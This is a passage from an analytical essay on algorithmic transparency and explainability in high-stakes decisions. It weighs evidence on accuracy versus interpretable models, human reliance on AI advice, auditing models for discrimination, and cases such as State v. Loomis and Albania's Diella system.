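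Their argument against relying on explanations is a kind of regress. If a second algorithm explains the first, people have to trust the second, which may ignore important variables or mislead them in some other way, and they would need a third to check it. This is a fair objection to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a short points table, which doesn't need a second algorithm to explain it.

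Durán and Jongsma say that a reliable system justifies a doctor in believing its result, but not yet in acting on it, so their claim doesn't fully support replacing explanation with accuracy. Suppose a program correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. To keep the baby safe, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Accuracy can't settle which of them is right, so Durán and Jongsma think doctors and patients still have to deliberate.

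Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that belief and action are hard to separate. A program that recommends a course of chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can find them if the program is opaque. Durán and Jongsma's suggestion that programs should rank several treatments and list their risks would help, although a ranking also depends on how the program weighs different outcomes.

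Véliz and colleagues also worry that reliability may not last. They imagine a program that has learned to rate cancers as severe in patients from one postcode, where a factory pollutes the area. Five years later the factory closes and the risk disappears, but the program still rates these patients' cancers as severe, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Nobody notices, because a patient who didn't need an operation looks just like one whom the operation saved. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would expose the error. London asks for such trials too, but hospitals would have to keep repeating them. If doctors knew that the program used the postcode, they might think of the factory when it closed. The comparison with aspirin is weakest here, because the way aspirin works does not change with local conditions.

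### Whether readable models are less accurate

If a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, nobody has to choose between accuracy and explanation. Rudin calls it a myth that the two necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for data made up of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or number of missed payments. She argues that simple and complex models often do about equally well on such data once someone has prepared it carefully. People who can read a model can also find and correct faults in the data, which may make the next version more accurate than the opaque one would have been.

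Rudin also argues more generally that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that it would be surprising if none of them were simple. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find one.

Later measurements mostly support her. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022, including one on public policy and one on fraud detection, and reports that such research has found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. According to Hackstadt, recent research has found either a fairly small loss of accuracy in clinical settings or none. But a study could find no trade-off either because the simple models were as accurate as the complex ones or because people found the simple ones no easier to understand.

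The result also depends on the task. A points table is unlikely to work on an X-ray, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Text is an intermediate case. Researchers have often used a set of 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half written by paid workers who had never stayed at the hotel. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) cites an earlier result in which people recognised the fakes at most 62% of the time, while a linear model got about 87% right. The linear model adds up a weight for each word. Anyone can look up the weight of a particular word, but nobody could keep the whole list in mind.

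So the lender cannot assume that providing explanations means making 30 extra mistakes per 1,000 applications. It has the kind of data on which Rudin expects simple models to do well, so it should first try to build a better table.

### Other ways to the same ends

Krishnan (2020) defends the fourth premise in *Against Interpretability*. She thinks people who want to justify their decisions or avoid discrimination assume they need an interpretable model, which is only one possible solution, and so overlook others that might work.

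In Buijsman's account, she considers three purposes of explanation. A doctor who needs to justify believing a diagnosis can cite the system's reliability. A bank that wants to avoid discrimination can compare outcomes for different groups and correct any bias without having to interpret the model. A doctor who disagrees with a program can weigh its answer against her own if she knows which features it considered.

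Krishnan adds that an account of what happens inside a network would often be useless as a justification anyway. Pedeferri, in a summary of Krishnan's paper (2021), compares it to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired.

Her answer on discrimination seems right for large groups, for the same reason that Taylor recommends judging systems by their outcomes. It is less helpful to an individual contesting a decision, who may accept every fact in the file and still think the system drew the wrong conclusion. Buijsman sees no good alternative to an explanation in such cases.

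Buijsman discusses a scheme by Henin and Le Métayer in which people propose a different rule for decisions like theirs and test it against the system's own. He objects that nobody knows where an opaque system draws the line between approval and refusal, so it would remain unclear why the new rule was better. This objection is not quite convincing, because if the proposed rule predicts repayment more accurately on 10,000 past loans, the bank has a reason to adopt it even if nobody knows why it works. But hardly any refused applicants could come up with such a rule or get the loan records needed to test it.

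### The system and the person who uses it

Buijsman mainly disputes the fifth premise. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision with the system's advice, so the combined accuracy of the person and the system is what matters. Overruling a system that answers yes or no improves accuracy only if the system was wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. Suppose a program gets 85 of 100 cases right and a doctor overrules it in 20. If the program was wrong in 8 of those 20, she corrects 8 answers but makes 12 right answers wrong, and the total correct falls from 85 to 81.

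One of Buijsman's examples is an experiment with 200 people, reported in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues, 2023). Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, saw advice from a program that was 86% accurate, and could then change their answer. They earned 12 cents for each correct answer. Half also saw an explanation that highlighted in colour the words that had influenced the program. Buijsman reports that the group without explanations was right 55.5% of the time before seeing the advice and 53.9% afterwards. When the program disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. He concludes that an accurate program made no difference because people ignored it.

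The design of the experiment undermines this reading. Schemmer and colleagues wanted to see how people respond to both good and bad advice, so they chose equal numbers of reviews that the program had classified correctly and incorrectly. The program's accuracy was 86% overall but 50% on the reviews that participants saw. Someone who always followed it would have scored 50%, less than participants scored on their own, so it was sensible of them to resist its advice.

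The design does let researchers measure two skills separately. For example, a participant might at first be wrong about four reviews that the program got right, and right about five that it got wrong. If she then changes her mind about one of the four, she follows good advice 25% of the time. If she keeps her answer on four of the five, she resists bad advice 80% of the time. Her total score stays the same because she gains one correct answer and loses another, so a researcher who looked only at the total would miss both rates.

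Buijsman's other main example is better evidence. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, judging only the candidates' mathematical ability. The first 12 were for practice, and the other 32 counted towards the results. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had a program that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was.

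The recruiters with the 85% program were less accurate than those with the 75% program. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the recommendation. Dell'Acqua explains this with a mathematical model in which a recruiter can always find the right answer by making an effort. Suppose she dislikes the effort as much as a 20-point drop in her chance of being right. If the program leaves her 75% sure, she checks and gets the answer right. If a better program leaves her 85% sure, she doesn't check, and is wrong in 15 of 100 such cases.

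In the experiment, effort helped much less than in the model. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker program and 74.4% with the better one. The last two figures are so close that Collins doubts the difference would appear again in a repeat of the study. The recruiters also read different descriptions of the two programs, which said that one had been performing "very well" and the other "well", so it is unclear what they were responding to.

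Recruiters with the better program were right 74.4% of the time, but would have reached 85% by accepting everything it recommended. Collins says they relied on it too little. This supports Buijsman's claim that we can infer little from a system's accuracy about the decisions people make with it, but it doesn't show that the recruiters needed explanations. Collins would remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks altogether.

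A defender of the outcome-based case could accept that. Buijsman replies that rules such as the EU's AI Act commonly require human oversight of high-risk systems, although those rules can change. A stronger reply is that Dell'Acqua could measure accuracy only because he had everyone's test results. An employer who had those results would not need to read the applications, and one who doesn't have them can't easily tell whether the program is right 85% of the time.

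People also find it hard to adjust how much they rely on a program, even when they know how accurate it is. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, people who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those who were told 60% agreed with it 75% of the time. Some of this agreement is coincidence, since a person and a model can reach the same answer independently, but the difference between the groups is small given how far apart the stated accuracies were.

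### What people do with an explanation

So far, explanations have mostly not helped people to use AI advice better. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write that explanations and other added support have rarely brought the hoped-for gains when people and AI decide together. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with help from a program. Some saw a heatmap of the words that had influenced the program, while others learned how accurate it was. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses the data and finds that the accuracy figure did more to help people tell when to follow the program and when to trust themselves. This isn't surprising, because a reader who sees "luxury" marked as a sign of a fake still doesn't know whether fake reviews use the word more often.

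Explanations can even do harm. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on language models' answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. In another experiment, 400 people solved logic puzzles and estimated quantities from pictures. The researchers tried a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only hinted at the answer. Each reduced excessive reliance in at least some cases, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

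*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation that fits this pattern. People who said they would rely on an AI system tended to use its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on the system less. The correlation with explanation use was weak (0.26), and it may only mean that people who already trust a system more readily believe its explanations.

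Buijsman knows that the evidence looks bad for explanations, but argues that most of these experiments never tested real ones. In several of them, people who had seen an explanation were no better at predicting what the system would do next. If an explanation is supposed to produce understanding, and understanding lets people predict, then these people had not received a successful explanation. This argument could be used to excuse every failure, although researchers can at least check separately whether an explanation improves prediction. The criterion also creates a problem for Buijsman, because the methods that fail it include feature attributions and counterfactuals, which are what lenders and hospitals can actually provide.

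He also has some positive evidence. In two studies, researchers designed explanations for a particular task so that people could easily check the system's answer against them. People relied on the system less when it was wrong and made better decisions overall. Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that supplied answers either with or without an explanation. Those who saw only answers came to rely on the chatbot more, and they kept relying on it just as much when its accuracy dropped.

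Spatola's result seems to conflict with the finding that explanations increase reliance on wrong answers. The most likely reason for the difference is that only some explanations give people something they can check. People can check whether each step in a puzzle's solution follows, but a coloured word in a hotel review gives them nothing to check, and an articulate paragraph about an unfamiliar topic may simply sound competent. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that a preference for accurate but opaque systems could itself be a lethal prejudice, because patients benefit only if doctors interpret the outputs well. Given the experimental evidence, this argument supports explanations that doctors can check more than it supports explanations in general.

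### Trust in an unwelcome ruling

Explanations also affect how people react to decisions about them. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Participants were told nothing more, how the AI worked, or how it had reached its recommendation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) reports that confidence in the reliability of the process was 4.22 on a seven-point scale among those given an explanation, compared with 2.82 among those given none. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it reached its recommendation.

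The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. This has some value, and the court may deserve the trust. But the rulings were imaginary, so the study can't show whether the people who lost interest in appealing had good grounds to appeal. Explanations would also increase trust in a court that had made a mistake. That is worrying if explanations are meant to help people contest decisions, since the defendant with the strongest case may be among those who decide not to appeal. On average, though, people still leaned slightly towards appealing.

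### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman accepts that nobody can yet properly explain the most advanced systems, and he doesn't want to ban them from high-stakes decisions. He proposes that people should be able to explain the final decision, even if they can't explain a system that contributed to it. This rules out most arrangements in which the system recommends a decision and a person approves it, but it allows a system to do some other part of the work.

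The first is a program that helps doctors diagnose sepsis by suggesting possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty. It does not determine whether a patient has sepsis. Doctors make the diagnosis from the test results, which they understand and can explain to the patient. But this explanation covers only the tests they ran. If the program never suggests the test that would have found the disease, nobody may be able to explain why it didn't.

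In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists who usually examine each image. The AI and the remaining radiologist worked independently, and if either found signs of cancer, the woman had further tests. This detected more cancers and took less of the radiologists' time. If only the AI flagged an image, the woman cannot find out why, but the further tests will show whether she has cancer. The radiologist never sees the AI's assessment, so cannot ignore it or follow it blindly. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses experiments including the hotel-review studies, likewise finds that combining independent judgements by people and AI is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

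The third example is the most similar to lending. A health insurer's system scores each claim and pays the high-scoring ones automatically. An employee assesses the rest without AI, on the understanding that they are complicated, and pays many of them. Nobody needs an explanation for a paid claim, and anyone whose claim is rejected can ask the employee who rejected it why.

A lender could do the same. Suppose its network approves 600 of 1,000 applications and sends the other 400 to loan officers, who don't see the scores. An officer could then give every refused applicant reasons and reconsider the decision. But if the network is more accurate than the officers, the lender has stopped using it for the people who most need an accurate decision. An applicant who would have repaid, but whom the officer wrongly refuses, gets an explanation instead of a loan. The officers also know that the network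 didn't approve these 400 people, and may hold it against them. And the arrangement depends on the officers' ability to say truthfully why they refused someone, which psychologists have good reason to doubt.

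## The argument that algorithms make decisions more transparent

A lender whose loan officers can't say truthfully why they refused someone has a problem with opacity even if it uses no algorithm at all. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that adding an algorithm can make such decisions more transparent. The four of them, a computer scientist, two economists and a legal scholar, are concerned with decisions that select people from a pool, as in hiring, lending and bail, and with how a court could find out whether anyone has discriminated. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

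1. People's reasons for choosing one candidate over another are often hidden from others, and sometimes from themselves.
2. To train a model, someone has to specify which outcome it should predict, which inputs it may use and which past cases it should learn from.
3. An organisation can store all this along with the finished model, and investigators can examine it and run the model again.
4. Investigators can then find out where a gap between groups comes from, and what it would cost to reduce it.
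5. So if the law makes organisations keep these records and open them to investigators, discrimination and trade-offs will be easier to detect than when people decide alone.

The argument does not depend on anyone being able to read the model. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that algorithms are in one sense fundamentally opaque, because the only way to know what a program will do is to run it. But an investigator can run it as often as necessary. They also warn that without rules on storage and access, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

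A police chief can say she wants to hire "good officers" without defining the term. Whoever builds a model for her has to decide whether "good" means making many arrests or getting on well with local people, and that choice will change the makeup of the force. Once people have chosen the outcome to predict, the inputs, the past cases to train on and the training method, the data determine the rest, such as how much a college degree counts. Kleinberg and colleagues infer that any discrimination the model adds must come from one of these human choices, which gives investigators a short list of places to look.

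### Rerunning a hiring decision

In their main example, a woman sues a real estate company that has hired fewer women than men. She has more years of schooling than the men it hired. The company answers that it cares more about work experience, and the men had more of it. Her lawyers suspect that the company came up with this reason afterwards. If the managers judged each applicant as a whole, without a formula, the lawyers can question them in court, but no manager is likely to admit discriminating. Statistics may not help either, because a company that has hired ten people in five years, based on perhaps 20 relevant qualifications, provides too few cases to compare.

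Suppose instead that the company used a model that scores applicants from 0 to 100 and invited everyone who scored at least 70. The company has kept 1,000 applications, half of them from women, and the model passed 150 men and 100 women. An auditor takes the applications of the 400 rejected women, changes only the recorded sex and runs the model again. If 30 now pass, the model rejected those 30 because they were women. American law forbids this even if the statistics support it.

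If none of them passes, the model doesn't use the recorded sex directly, but it may use a proxy. The auditor might then remove career breaks from the same 400 applications and find that 45 women pass. If few men have taken such breaks, the breaks account for most of the gap. This doesn't show that the company broke the law, because people who have taken a break may sell fewer houses. But the auditor now knows which hiring rule to ask about, and a company may have to show that such a rule is necessary for its business if it puts women at a disadvantage.

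The auditor can also retrain the model to predict a different outcome. In Kleinberg and colleagues' hypothetical case, the company had told its developers to predict an employee's sales in the first year. A model trained to predict sales over two years does not disadvantage women and costs the company almost nothing. The company would then struggle to defend its choice of first-year sales. Retraining can also expose tampering. If someone had secretly lowered every woman's score, an auditor who trained a new model from the same materials would probably get more accurate predictions than the company did.

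Algorithms also make trade-offs easier to see. Suppose that hiring the 100 people with the highest predicted sales would bring in 30 women and $50 million in sales, while hiring 100 people by another ranking would bring in 40 women and $49.8 million. A company that defends the first ranking as a business necessity would have to explain why 0.4% of those sales justifies hiring ten fewer women. These figures are only predictions, but a manager who hires by instinct could not provide them.

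Nobody can test a manager this way. If the lawyers handed her the same application with a man's name on it, she would remember the first version or guess what they were testing. If they asked whether she would have invited a man, she could only guess. They cannot erase ten years of her experience and retrain her to care about something else.

However, a test that changes one input and leaves the rest alone can produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 24-year-old with 15 years of experience. A model may score them strangely because its training data included no one like them, in which case the result reveals little about how it scores real people.

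### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they choose as they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people usually have no direct access to the processes behind their choices and instead infer a plausible reason. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose what they thought was the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

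Kleinberg and colleagues describe an experiment from 1974 that suggests how an honest manager could mislead a court. White students who interviewed job applicants sat further away from Black applicants than from white applicants and spent less time with them. In a second round, trained interviewers were randomly assigned to treat people the way the students had treated either Black or white applicants. Observers gave worse ratings to the people who were treated as the Black applicants had been. A manager who behaved like the students could truthfully say she hired the person who interviewed better.

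In 2005, researchers found an effect they called choice blindness. They showed people photographs of two faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph, or sometimes used sleight of hand to substitute the other one, and asked people to explain their choice. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, report that participants pointed out only 13% of the swaps. After most swaps, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, these explanations did not differ significantly from those for unswapped photographs in features such as certainty, detail and emotion.

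Grassi and colleagues suspected that people notice more than they admit. In two experiments, 64 people chose between pairs of pictures on a screen, and the computer swapped eight of each person's 30 choices. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, widened after a swap whether or not they mentioned it. Afterwards they also identified swaps they had not mentioned at the time. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are less blind to their own choices than the original result suggested. But this gives little reason to trust people's explanations, since many participants apparently gave reasons for choices they knew they had not made.

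Other recent evidence is more favourable. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine features, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers used each person's choices to calculate how much weight they gave each feature, then compared these weights with the ones the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

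About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those people were excluded. People also described their own choices more accurately than did observers who had seen all of those choices, so they were probably not just inferring their reasons from what they had done.

A manager may therefore know well that she cares more about experience than about education. But nobody had a motive to hide a preference for a large kitchen, and the features were listed on the screen, so the result doesn't show that she would notice if an applicant's name had influenced her. The claim that people's reasons are hidden is most plausible for influences they would be ashamed of or have never considered, which matter most in a discrimination case.

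The method used by Morris and colleagues also shows that people are somewhat easier to test than Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. A researcher could give a manager 100 invented applications with varying features and calculate from her decisions what she cares about. But she would know she was in a study, and might choose more carefully than she had at work.

### Whether machines face a double standard

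If people can't fully explain themselves, it may be unreasonable to demand that machines do. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that regulators hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. For example, a House of Lords committee proposed in 2018 that no AI system should substantially affect someone's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this delays the use of neural networks. Judges do not meet that standard. Their published reasons may conceal motives they are hardly aware of, and higher courts rarely revisit a judge's impression of whether a witness was telling the truth.

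Zerilli and colleagues rely on a distinction drawn by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can explain what a thing does by its physics, by its design, or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. People normally explain each other's actions by taking this stance. We can say that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, without knowing the state of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of algorithms should be similar. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They think the standard for explanations should depend on how much is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

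This standard may be too easy to meet, because an explanation can satisfy its audience without containing any information. In an experiment that they and Kleinberg and colleagues both cite, someone with five pages to copy asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. Without a reason, 60% of people agreed. With the words "because I have to make copies", which add nothing, 93% agreed. When the person had 20 pages, the empty reason no longer helped, so people do pay attention when more is at stake.

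*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends the double standard with two arguments. The first concerns Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. The software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. Investigators needed to know that the engineers had allowed a single faulty sensor to cause a disaster, not just that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct this.

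Human behaviour sometimes needs an explanation of this sort too, as when a neurological disorder makes someone shout insults. However, scientists understand the brain's design much less well than engineers understand software, and can't easily change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people are more responsible for algorithms than for each other because they can design algorithms as they like.

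Their second argument concerns networks to which nobody can sensibly attribute beliefs. A network that recognises dogs might multiply the seventh power of one pixel's value by the cube root of another's, and so on, and use the result to decide whether a picture contains a dog. No belief that people have about dogs corresponds to this number. A simpler account in familiar terms might misdescribe what the network does, so Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only the technical explanation is left. This counts against the view that an everyday explanation is always available, but the technical one would be of little use to a driver who wants to know why her insurance is so expensive.

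Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Zerilli and colleagues, writing in the same year, said they knew of nobody who had argued this. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, a double standard has a fairly simple justification, at least for audits. Investigators can demand a stored copy of a model and run it a thousand times, which is often inexpensive, but they can't do the same to a manager. People also have a right to privacy that machines lack, as Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in a footnote.

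Some philosophers defend a "symmetry thesis", which holds that a decision needs explaining because of what was decided and why, not because a machine made it. They imagine an overworked doctor who tells a patient by phone that she has heart problems and needs surgery, but explains nothing. The patient, they argue, has as much reason to complain as if a program had made the diagnosis. They also doubt that any decision is purely automated, since people always choose the training data and the thresholds.

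This seems right about what the patient deserves to know, but the hospital may have to find it out differently for the doctor than for the program. It can ask the doctor what she saw on the scan and compare her answer with the image. To find out what the program responded to, it needs access to the program and records of its inputs. Applicants and patients can therefore have the same claim to an explanation whether a person or a machine made the decision, while auditors have reason to ask for more documentation of the machine.

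### Fictitious résumés and real patients

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested employers roughly as an auditor would test a model. They sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, each randomly given a white-sounding or Black-sounding name. About 9.7% of the résumés with white-sounding names led to a call from the employer, compared with 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names, so white applicants would get about 50% more calls for the same qualifications.

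This is strong evidence that employers as a group discriminated, but it doesn't show which ones did. Each employer received only a few of the résumés, and most called nobody. An employer who called one white applicant and no Black ones may have discriminated or may have preferred that résumé for other reasons. Kleinberg and colleagues point out how much this matters in court. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer presented statistics showing that such sentences were more common when the offender was Black and the victim white. The US Supreme Court rejected his challenge because he had not proved discrimination in his own case. The résumé study also couldn't show what the employers were thinking or what would have changed their minds.

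Mullainathan later took part in a study with very different results. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that scores patients to help American hospitals decide who should get extra care, such as more attention from nurses. The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for extra care if their score was in the top 3%. Black patients had to be sicker to reach that threshold, averaging 4.8 chronic illnesses there compared with 3.8 for white patients.

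The researchers traced the gap to the developers' decision to use the predicted cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but hospitals and doctors spent about 1,800 dollars a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. If the hospital had chosen equally sick patients regardless of race, the share of Black patients among those selected automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

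The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. The two groups then worked together on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Under the original version, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new version reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. No one has found a comparable way to retrain thousands of employers.

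The case supports Kleinberg and colleagues' view that people make the important choices and that investigators can identify and change them. It also shows the limits of changing one input at a time. The program did not use race as an input, so an auditor could not have changed it and would have found no direct discrimination. The researchers discovered the bias because they could compare the scores with separate information about patients' health.

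Auditors of a hiring model often have nothing comparable. If biased managers wrote the performance reviews that a company uses to train its model, the model may predict those reviews perfectly, and an auditor who has no other measure of the employees' work can't tell how biased the reviews are. The company also doesn't know how well the people it rejected would have worked. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and consider it critically important. For example, an employer who hires women only if they interviewed poorly will have data in which women seem to do worse than men with the same qualifications.

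### State v. Loomis

Obermeyer and colleagues could do their study because a hospital gave them its data. Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin man whose judge had cited a score from COMPAS, could not get comparable access to that program's secret method. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld his sentence. It reasoned that Loomis had seen his scores and could check the information behind them, which came from public records and his own answers. It also ruled that a score must not decide a sentence by itself, and that judges who receive one must be warned that the company does not disclose how the program weighs different factors.

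Testing a program can show how it uses information, which checking the information alone cannot. Loomis and the state agreed that COMPAS took sex into account, but they disagreed about how. Loomis thought it counted being a man as a risk factor, whereas the state argued that it only used sex to compare him with other men. Anyone able to run the program could have changed "male" to "female" and seen whether the score changed. The court instead reasoned that using sex was acceptable if it made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

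The warning to judges is a poor substitute. A judge who reads that nobody may know how the program weighs its factors still has a score in front of her. She cannot tell whether to give it more weight or less, and the defendant cannot tell how much weight she gave it.

Kleinberg and colleagues can rightly reply that the case shows what happens without the rules they ask for, and nothing about COMPAS suggests that it is too complex to test. But their conclusion depends heavily on those rules, and the companies that own the models have an interest in preventing them. European applicants have been in a better position since 2025, when the CJEU ruled that a company must disclose its trade secrets at least to the court or the data protection authority.

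Kleinberg and colleagues limit their argument to models that stay fixed. Models that learn continually from new data, such as those used in search engines and online advertising, can be hard to test even with full access, because their owners may not keep enough records to reconstruct the version that made a particular decision.

The argument also assumes that someone has trained the model for the decision in question. An employer who asks a general-purpose language model to pick the best applicants doesn't have to specify an outcome such as first-year sales. The instruction "find good workers" is no more precise than one a manager might give. An auditor could still change a name on an application and run the model again, if the developer hasn't replaced the model, but would have no record of what the employer was trying to predict.

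### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella to his government. He promised that Diella would make all decisions on public tenders, making them "100-percent corruption-free" and the spending "perfectly transparent" (Dawn, 2025). Rama thought it hard to be fair in "a country of cousins". Koha repeats the claim that Diella's work can be audited. A week later, Diella addressed parliament as an animated woman in traditional dress (Fortune, 2025).

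Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant that helped people obtain documents from a government website. After the initial excitement, DW found it still there, giving visitors simple answers. In October 2026, the economy minister expected the government to begin using AI in procurement that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. In November 2026, the Albanian Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* quoted Rama as saying that the government was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system.

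Under the current plan, Diella will collect information about companies from more than 40 public registers and oversee the technical specifications and the evaluation of bids. People will still make the decisions. More than a year after the original promise, the government had not yet built the system meant to fulfil it and had given up the idea that Diella would decide alone.

Prosecutors have been investigating the agency that developed Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. According to the Tirana Times, prosecutors also allege that suspects used threats and violence to make competing companies withdraw their complaints.

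If these allegations are true, a model that evaluated bids would not have exposed the fraud, because it would have received only the bids that companies dared to submit. An official could also write specifications that only one company can meet, and the model would then correctly choose that company. An auditor who changed the bidders' names and ran the model again would find nothing wrong. Someone would have to examine how the officials wrote the specifications and why companies withdrew, as the prosecutors are doing, to find the corruption.

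Diella also shows that calling a system transparent because it is an AI means little. Kleinberg and colleagues' argument would apply to Diella only if the government published, or at least stored, its rule for ranking bids, the information it uses and every version of its software. Rama gave a more useful measure of openness in the same speech, when he said that direct negotiations without prior notice had fallen from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the past year. Outsiders can check a figure like this against public records without testing an algorithm.

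### Testable behaviour and intelligible reasons

Suppose an auditor tests the lender's neural network on 10,000 past applications and finds that changing the applicant's address would reverse 600 decisions. No loan officer would have told the lender this about her own decisions, and perhaps none could have known it. The auditor can also measure how many more applicants from poor neighbourhoods the network refuses, train a version that ignores the address, and report how many more borrowers would default. The auditor can do all this even though nobody can follow how the network reaches its output. Kleinberg and colleagues are right that this is a form of transparency that human decisions rarely offer.

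Kleinberg and colleagues also claim that it becomes easier to discover why the decision-maker picked certain factors. This is true of factors that people chose, such as cost in the health-care program, where any patient could understand the reason and object to it. But nobody at the lender decided to count the address against anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a model may use one of several related factors and that this does not establish causation. The address might matter because of local unemployment, because the bank used to lend on worse terms there, or because it stands in for race.

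The auditor's test results can therefore show a refused applicant that her address made a difference, and how much, but not why it should count. A loan officer could have given her a reason, such as a belief that people in that area move away without paying. That reason might have been prejudiced, or not the real one, but she could have argued with it.

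## Objectivity as consistency and accuracy

The lender might admit that its network gives no reasons anyone can argue with, and still prefer it to a loan officer on the ground that it is objective. That word covers several merits, and a system can have one without the others. The philosopher Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, distinguishes eight senses and argues that none reduces to another. In decisions about people, "objective" usually means one of four things:

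- treating like cases alike, whoever makes the decision
- being right about the facts, such as whether a borrower will repay
- being impartial between persons
- being free of values

Treating like cases alike is close to what Douglas calls procedural objectivity. Her example is a multiple-choice test, where every marker who uses the same key gives the same score. Agreement between independent methods is one sign of accuracy, as when a birdwatcher identifies a bird by both its colouring and its song.

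Historians have traced how people came to treat these meanings as one. Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) describes how accountants, engineers and officials adopted fixed rules of calculation, which gave the public a reason to trust them without relying on their personal judgement. Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison (1992) found an ideal of "mechanical objectivity" among nineteenth-century scientists, who tried to keep interpretation out of their pictures of nature, for instance by using photographs instead of idealised drawings. Douglas thinks this ideal combined rule-following and self-restraint with the belief that personal interpretation makes results less reliable.

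People who call algorithms objective often see that a program applies the same rule to everyone and infer that it must get more cases right. But a rule also leaves things out, and Porter thought numbers bring order partly by omitting "much of what is difficult or obscure". Whether a model can be impartial or free of values depends on choices its developers make. Consistency and accuracy are easier to measure, and researchers have been measuring them since long before neural networks were trained on loan applications.

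### Formulas against experts

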